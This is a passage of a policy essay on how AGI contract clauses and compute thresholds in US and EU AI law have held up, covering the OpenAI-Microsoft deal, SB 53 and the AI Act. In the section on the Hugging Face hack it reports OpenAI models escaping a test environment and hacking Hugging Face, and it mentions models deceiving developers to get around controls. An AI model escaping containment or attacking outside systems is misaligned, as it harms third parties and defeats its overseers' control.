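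A board can weigh all kinds of evidence, including kinds that the contract's drafters did not foresee. But this board was OpenAI's, and OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. By 2025 the companies' chief executives disagreed in line with these interests, though both may have been sincere. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman believed OpenAI was on the verge of being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella was sceptical.

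The definition would not have settled the argument. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone can measure what a system does for the economy before businesses use it, or when legal and ethical concerns slow its use. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to define. For example, a system might do an auditor's work better than most auditors in a country where only a human may sign the accounts. One reasonable person could count auditing as work the system has mastered, and another could wait until clients stopped paying human auditors.

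In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. He and Pachocki later said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. A research team can work that way, but OpenAI and Microsoft have billions of dollars at stake and cannot leave the definition until later.

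### The $100 billion definition

Microsoft and OpenAI had already tried a more concrete definition. Under an unpublished 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Information reported this in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes the passage.

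The $100 billion figure came from the investors' profit caps. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed planning documents from early 2023 in court in May 2026. They gave a target return of $92 billion on its early investments of about $13 billion. That is about seven times its money, in line with Altman's remark that the cap was by then in single digits. If the two sets of documents count profits in the same way, Microsoft's share made up most of the $100 billion.

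This is quite sensible as a commercial term, because Microsoft would lose its access only once OpenAI could afford to pay it in full. But it could fail as a definition of AGI in two ways. A company that earned $10 billion a year from a useful but limited chatbot would reach $100 billion in ten years without building anything like AGI. And if five companies built AGI at about the same time, competition might push prices so low that none of them ever earned $100 billion from it. The definition works best if only one company builds AGI and can set its own price.

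The reported test still required some judgement, because it depended on whether OpenAI's systems had the ability to generate the profits, even if OpenAI had not yet earned them. Someone would have had to forecast the earnings of a new technology, and the two companies could have disagreed about that for years.

### An expert panel and two dates

In October 2025, as part of the recapitalization, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI (2025) also announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This ended the original safeguard, because Microsoft could now use AGI commercially and the panel's decision affected only what else Microsoft received.

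Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This research included models OpenAI intended only for internal use, which could matter a great deal if a laboratory kept its strongest system to itself. It excluded model architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and Microsoft kept its rights to those.

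Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI on its own or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as far larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

With a panel, OpenAI no longer judges its own case, but the definition remains a problem because independent experts can disagree about "most economically valuable work" as easily as the companies can. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would choose the experts, how many had to agree or how long they could take. The panel could prevent OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but OpenAI did not mention any power for the panel to act if the company never declared it.

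A date leaves much less to argue about, but it is unrelated to the technology. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would have expired in 2032 whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2035.

### The terms since April 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had arrived were unchanged. They amended the contract two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

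| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
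| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | No change announced |

OpenAI did not mention AGI or the panel in the announcement, but Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The clause is clearly gone for the licence, the payments and the exclusivity, but less certainly for the research rights, which could in principle still end early if a panel verified AGI.

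When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that the "AGI era" had arrived (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). If the 2019 contract had still applied, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask whether he was speaking for the board, but under the new terms his statement did not put Microsoft's licence in doubt.

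A wrong forecast may explain only part of this change, because the clause's ambiguity made it harder to keep but both companies also had other reasons to drop it. OpenAI designed the contract as though AGI would be a recognizable event, since otherwise "pre-AGI technologies" would have no clear boundary, but the design alone is fairly weak evidence of a forecast. The companies' stated reasons in 2026 do fit this explanation, as OpenAI wrote of wanting "certainty", "long-term clarity" and "greater predictability". But a perfectly clear trigger would also have threatened Microsoft's business, perhaps more, and OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers whatever happened with AGI.

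### Whether the clauses mattered without taking effect

A clause can influence people even if the condition that triggers it is never met. For example, a fire insurance policy may persuade a factory owner to install sprinklers, so the policy can be useful even if the factory never burns down.

The Microsoft clause affected the company's bargaining with OpenAI. In June 2025 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the clause removed, which suggests that Microsoft thought the clause mattered. In October Microsoft supported the recapitalization and received rights to models built after AGI.

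But OpenAI got Microsoft's approval by giving up what the clause was meant to protect. The nonprofit benefited indirectly, since it owns about a quarter of the company that the deal made possible. Still, OpenAI used the clause as a bargaining chip, and the public, for whose sake OpenAI had supposedly held AGI back, was not represented in the negotiation. The clause had also given Microsoft a reason to obstruct the restructuring, so it is not obvious that OpenAI gained overall.

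There is less evidence that the Charter's promise changed anything. The closest OpenAI came to stopping and assisting was in November 2023, when its board, having just fired Altman, approached Anthropic about a merger. *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* (Palazzolo) reports that this was part of an effort to persuade Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to take over OpenAI, and that he quickly turned the job down. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* (Drew). The Charter may have made the idea easier for the board to consider, but the board's need for a chief executive that weekend is enough to explain the approach, even if nobody believed that Anthropic was within two years of AGI.

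The leading companies started cooperating in 2026, without waiting for anyone to pull ahead. OpenAI revealed in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Amodei had just published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, which Altman promptly supported. The companies shared the worry about a race that OpenAI had expressed in 2018, but they acted on it as near-equals.

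They also faced an antitrust problem that OpenAI had not addressed in the Charter. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, according to *AI's pacing pact meets its first antitrust test* (Linford, 2026). Whatever the court decides about that claim, a promise to "stop competing with" a rival is even more open to an antitrust suit. Amodei had asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation between the companies. OpenAI's 2018 promise may have needed the same help, even if a single leader had appeared and everyone had agreed on its chances.

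## American laws that begin at 10^26 operations

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report to the government on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order lasted fifteen months, but California used the same threshold in a law that took effect in January 2026, and New York used it in one that takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers assumed that the most capable models would take the most computing power to train. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

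### Why lawmakers counted operations

Lawmakers chose training compute because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can verify it, and it is expensive. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Performing 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, which few universities or start-ups could pay.

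In its comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the legal research institute LawAI defends thresholds as a way to keep rules proportionate and narrow, but warns that exact numbers are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete".

How soon a compute threshold becomes obsolete depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If they want to cover the most capable models of the day, it can stay the same as long as those models use the most compute, even as last year's abilities come to require less.

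In the findings at the start of SB 53, its 2025 law, California's legislature cited the need to "track the frontier" without burdening smaller companies behind it. Legislators added that those companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They foresaw that dangerous abilities would take fewer resources to develop, and decided to deal with that later. They do not seem to have considered that a leading company's best models might fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

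### The executive order and SB 1047

Under Biden's order, developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department was supposed to define these models and keep the definition up to date. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The thousandfold gap suggests that the drafters thought the same amount of compute was more dangerous in some fields than in others. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in about twelve days.

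Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The general threshold was therefore about five times as high as anything on the market, and the order targeted the next generation of models. Biden's officials used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule that placed requirements on "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). President Trump revoked the order that month, and his administration abandoned the export rule in May. By outside estimates, nobody had released a model above 10^26 when the order ended, so the order was never really tested.

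California nearly enacted a much stricter law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at market prices for cloud computing. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

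A model had to meet both tests, and computing tends to get cheaper, so the cost test would have raised the amount of compute needed for the law to apply, even though better methods were a reason to lower that amount. At $2 an hour, 10^26 operations on the chip in the example above cost $139 million, and the law applies. At $1 an hour, they cost $69 million, and the law does not apply until the developer has used 1.44 × 10^26. The agency could not have fixed this by lowering the compute figure to 10^25, since a run of that size costs only $14 million even at the higher price.

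Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*). A group of experts he convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. That September he signed SB 53, which Wiener had written to put the group's recommendations into law. Its threshold was again 10^26 operations.

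### Which duties depend on the number

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with no cost test. A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained or started to train one. A frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. The duties below come from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

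| Duty | Developer above 10^26 operations | Developer above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Warn an authority of imminent risk to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
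| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about its own safety framework |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes, normally every three months |

All of these duties depend on the compute figure, even those that seem to depend on something else, such as catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose one in the legal sense, however dangerous it is. The figure also applies to each model separately. A company that has trained one model above the line is a frontier developer, but it has no duties to the state for its models below the line, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving them.

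Legislators had considered a broader law. To address opponents' concerns, they removed models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

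New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a $100 million cost test much like SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois has also passed a frontier law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring both laws, so if 10^26 was the wrong threshold for California, New York and Illinois have repeated the mistake.

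### How far the threshold has drifted

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 took 10^26/g^3 three years later, in October 2026.

The answer depends heavily on g. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses an efficiency doubling time of 16 months. This gives a g of about 1.7, far lower than the figures from Ho and colleagues or MIRI.

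| Yearly gain (g) | Source of the estimate | Operations needed in October 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Reason Foundation | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | The older estimate that MIRI disputes | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 | MIRI, low end | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 | MIRI, high end | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last row is hard to believe. A single A100 chip at full speed performs 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two and a half weeks, and nobody has trained a model comparable to the frontier models of 2023 with so little computation. A rate of 60 may describe some pairs of models released a year apart, but it cannot have held everywhere for three years.

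A commenter on MIRI's study suggests that the figure is so high partly because it depends heavily on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. The developers of both models are widely believed to have used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers matched those models with far less compute, partly because there was so much waste to remove.

Even at a rate of 3, though, the threshold is now about 27 times too high if it was meant to mark a fixed level of danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that it would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests indicated that those models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American ones.

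A law aimed at the frontier could have remained effective despite this drift, because developers can put what they save into even larger training runs. The largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations would have become 2.5 × 10^27 after three years, and every leading model would have been far above the 10^26 threshold. But in October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded it, including some from OpenAI and xAI, though it expected the other major laboratories to cross it soon.

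### Compute that the laws do not count

Developers can also make a model more capable with computing power that isn't counted toward the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that developers now rely much less on pre-training alone, and that regulators often don't count the computing power used for the newer methods.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, keeps it in-house, and then uses 2 × 10^25 to train a smaller model on its answers. The company releases only the smaller one. Under SB 53 the large model is a frontier model, and a company with enough revenue must tell the state about the risks of using it internally. But the law requires no public report for the smaller model, which owes much of its ability to the larger one. The state could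 argue that the large model's operations count toward the smaller model's total, but the law does not mention them. New York's original bill would have covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

Synthetic data poses a similar problem. A developer can have an existing model write millions of worked solutions, keep the correct ones and train a new model on them. Most of the computing power may go into writing the solutions, before the new model's training begins.

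Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, is less of a gap in California because SB 53 explicitly counts it toward the total, along with fine-tuning and any other material modification. If a company updates the same underlying model four times, the total for the latest version includes the original training run and all the later work, so a series of modest updates could eventually cross 10^26.

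A training threshold cannot capture inference compute, because users use it after training. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on an agent's inference compute changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model below the threshold may therefore outperform a model above it that is given less inference compute. Lawmakers would have to regulate use as well as training to address this.

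### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute use. Most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably fewer. Kaplan disclosed the same thing that day in Anthropic's paper on measuring capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the posts, says McCandlish admitted that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, but thought the issue had become too important to keep the information secret.

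backslashN (2026) noted the next day in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. The figure is therefore close to the quantity that SB 53 counts, and Anthropic did not get under 10^26 by leaving out the later stages.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the compute behind new models, replied to the post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26, but now thought they had involved about half as many chips as he had assumed. Such estimates are difficult partly because a chip can do at least twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An outsider who knows how many chips a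 company used, and for how long, can therefore still get the total badly wrong. Verifying it requires the developer's cooperation, or at least its records.

SB 53 requires no public report or notice of incidents for models below 10^26 operations. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, so the public may not have lost any information yet. But the legislature passed SB 53 partly because voluntary reporting was inconsistent, and reporting is voluntary again for most of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had kept every model under 10^26 operations, it would not be a frontier developer under the law, despite having far more than $500 million in revenue.

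This is good evidence that a forecast failed. Legislators wrote that they meant to cover frontier models, and they chose a threshold that would do so only if those models kept using the most compute. Some frontier models then fell below it. The failure is partial, though, since the largest models are probably still covered and other companies have not published comparable figures.

McCandlish expects the problem to get worse. He argues that as AI systems do more of the research that produces better methods, models could improve faster without larger training runs. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of each run.

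### The Hugging Face hack

According to IT之家, McCandlish also wrote that relying on the compute threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the scope of regulation.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. State officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

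"Reporting threshold" could refer to compute, as McCandlish believes, or to how much harm the hack did. SB 53 defines only four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A hack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage could qualify only as the fourth kind, even if the models behind it had used 10^27 operations.

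McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so he was presumably relying on someone else's account of the OpenAI models. The OpenAI example is therefore weaker evidence against the compute threshold than Anthropic's disclosure about its own models.

The ambiguity also affects Wiener's argument, which he made to Pho, that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of the narrower law. If the models used too little compute for SB 53, SB 1047 would not have covered them either, because it had the same 10^26 line and also a cost test. Wiener has a better case if the problem was the definition of an incident, because SB 1047 would have required a report when an event raised the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had occurred.

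### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the figure for large developers to 10^25. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 took 10^25 by January 2025, so the change would offset about 15 months of the three years of efficiency gains since October 2023. It would do more to restore coverage of frontier models, since a model can use considerably less than 10^26 operations and still exceed 10^25.

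On 30 November, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had appealed for a federal safety law, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument. Leading models use about 10^27 operations, so the threshold would also cover systems that use a hundredth as many, whose developers may be small firms. Compliance costs would burden these firms more than rich laboratories, giving the laboratories an advantage.

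Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened the comparison with 10^27. Some models that recently advanced the frontier used less than ten times 10^25 operations. But Sacks's worry about fixed costs is reasonable, because writing a safety framework takes roughly the same number of lawyers and engineers whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

How much this matters depends on whether the lower threshold comes with a revenue test. If California only changed 10^26 to 10^25 in SB 53, a developer with $50 million in revenue would still not need a safety framework. It would have to report incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and publish a few facts with each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A company that can spend $14 million on a training run can probably manage that. A start-up that makes small changes to somebody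 else's large model seems to be exempt, because a frontier developer must itself have used the required compute. If a federal law set the threshold at 10^25 with no revenue test, Sacks would have a strong case.

The current threshold exempts most of Anthropic's recent models, and Anthropic is asking to lose that exemption. A large company that asks for more regulation of its industry naturally invites suspicion. McCandlish responds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a lower threshold would bring more models under regulation from Anthropic than from most other developers. Outsiders cannot check this claim without the competitors' figures.

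### Whether compute works as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, propose compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and do not claim that it measures danger. Regulators or developers then test those models and decide what protections they need. On this view, it does little harm if the filter catches some harmless models, because regulators or developers will clear them after testing.

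In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. One of Hooker's examples is Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that did better than BLOOM, which was two years older and had 176 billion.

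Some of this evidence is less damaging to a first filter than it looks. If an old, inefficient model exceeds the threshold, its developer runs some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model is the serious error, because that model never reaches the tests that might reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore works only if the threshold is low enough that nearly every dangerous model exceeds it. It was reasonable to believe this about 10^26 in 2023, when building a much more capable model than GPT-4 seemed to require about that much compute, but it is hard to believe now.

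Hooker's objection still applies to a lower threshold, since nobody knows how long 10^25 would be low enough. But the alternatives have drawbacks too. If a law covered models by their measured abilities, developers could not know before training whether it would apply to them, and regulators would need reliable tests of those abilities. A law that covered companies by revenue or research spending would be harder to escape through better methods, but it could miss a new company with little revenue and a dangerous model.

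SB 53 also has only part of the second stage that Heim and Koessler's argument requires, which is a closer assessment of the models above the compute threshold. A large developer must assess its frontier models for catastrophic risk, but under a framework it writes itself. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has no such duty, so its model can cross the threshold without being assessed further.

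AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) offers another defense of the state laws, arguing that transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to let companies write their own frameworks, but a transparency law must also define which companies it covers. California and New York did this with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is the kind of detailed rule that fails to keep up with technology.

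### California's yearly review

California's legislators expected the 10^26 threshold to become outdated. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend whether to update them so that they still apply to models and developers at the frontier.

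A serious weakness of the review is that the department can only make recommendations. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained at the time that this was meant to help the bill keep up with technology. Legislators replaced this power with the yearly report. They may have had a principled reason, since the attorney general enforces the law and would also have been deciding who had to obey it. But changing the threshold now requires a new bill. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would by then have fallen by a further factor of six or more.

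The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the law requires the department to consider. The definition should be simple to apply, outsiders should be able to verify it, and developers should be able to find out early, ideally before training, whether it covers them. These criteria favour training compute over tests of ability, so the department seems more likely to recommend a different compute threshold than a different kind of measure. It must also consider thresholds used elsewhere and align with any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow, so California would have a reason to follow if Congress adopted 10^25.

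The department accepted public comments for its first review until 1 June 2026. The Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's disclosure both came later, but the department can still consider them as recent evidence.

Newsom's administration has meanwhile proposed much broader rules. In November 2026 it published recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. If the standards applied to every company, a developer could no longer avoid them by training below 10^26 operations. But the state would have to decide how much to require of a small company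 whose models pose little danger, a problem the compute threshold was meant to solve.

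## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. EU lawmakers let the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the number without a new law, a power that California's legislators chose not to give any official. The Commission had not used this power by early December 2026. Lawmakers also based the Act on two expectations that proved wrong: that an AI system would have a particular use, and that technical standards would be ready before the rules for high-risk AI began to apply.

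### Sorting AI by its use

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk into unacceptable, high and limited, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The risk level depended mostly on a system's purpose. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that sorts holiday photos faces hardly any requirements, even if both use the same methods. Other high-risk uses include education, law enforcement, border management and critical infrastructure. AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

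Regulating an AI system by its intended purpose works well when the system has one purpose, which its developer can state and test for. But people can use the same large language model to write a poem, mark an exam and screen a job applicant, and its developer may not know about any of these uses in advance. If only the seller of a hiring tool built on such a model had duties, a small software firm might have to answer for flaws in a model it didn't train and cannot inspect.

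During the negotiations, which produced an agreement in December 2023, the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member governments) added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. It covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Every provider of such a model must meet documentation and transparency requirements. Providers of the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026; it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

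The evidence that a forecast failed here comes mostly from the Act's design. The Commission based its 2021 proposal on the intended use of AI systems, and lawmakers then had to add a chapter for models that have no particular use. But such models already existed at the time of the proposal, since OpenAI had built GPT-3 the year before. The Commission may have seen them as components and thought it enough to regulate the finished product. Either way, the mistake was fairly easy to fix because the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT made the problem obvious.

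Lawmakers have since moved the Act a little further from relying on intended use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which began to apply on 2 December, covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers a system whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider of an ordinary image generator can therefore break the law without intending that use.

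### How Article 51 works

A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

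The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many businesses and other users the model has. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, regardless of how much compute its developer used.

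The European threshold was about half the computing power used to train GPT-4, according to outside estimates. That was low enough to cover the leading model already on sale, whereas Biden's order had targeted the next generation of models.

EU lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online edition of the text, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. An amendment takes effect if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, though either can extend that period by another three. The Commission could therefore change the threshold within about six months of deciding to.

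### Counting operations

The Act counts computing power used to improve a model's capabilities before release. That includes generating synthetic data, which Biden's order left out, as Epoch AI notes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describe two ways to estimate the total. A developer can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually achieved and the training time. Or it can start from the model. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is

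C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10^25 and is over. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates, because a large gap between them may reveal a false report.

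In July 2025 the Commission published guidance on which models the chapter covers. A draft earlier that year had suggested a threshold of 10^22 operations for general-purpose models, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The final guidance raised the threshold to 10^23, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported at the time that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and another 126 that might have been.

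The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough test for companies that modify someone else's model: a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This spares thousands of firms that make small adjustments, but compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used to train the original. With that training and more time to reason, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent. An outside firm could make a change that large with far less than a third of the original compute.

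### How many models will cross the line

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two of those with more than 10^26. To forecast these numbers, Kumar and Manning first projected the total computing power used for AI. They took growth estimates from two sources, 3.4 times a year and 6.3 times a year, and gave the lower one three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1. They then assumed that 40 percent of the computing power would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

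Next, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Developers concentrate their compute in the largest models. In 2023, about 90 percent of it went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the biggest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Finally, they counted the models above each threshold, and repeated the calculation with different assumptions to get a range.

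Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes a similar approach but starts from investment in the largest training run. It projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and far more by 2030.

| Forecast | Models counted | Range | Middle estimate |
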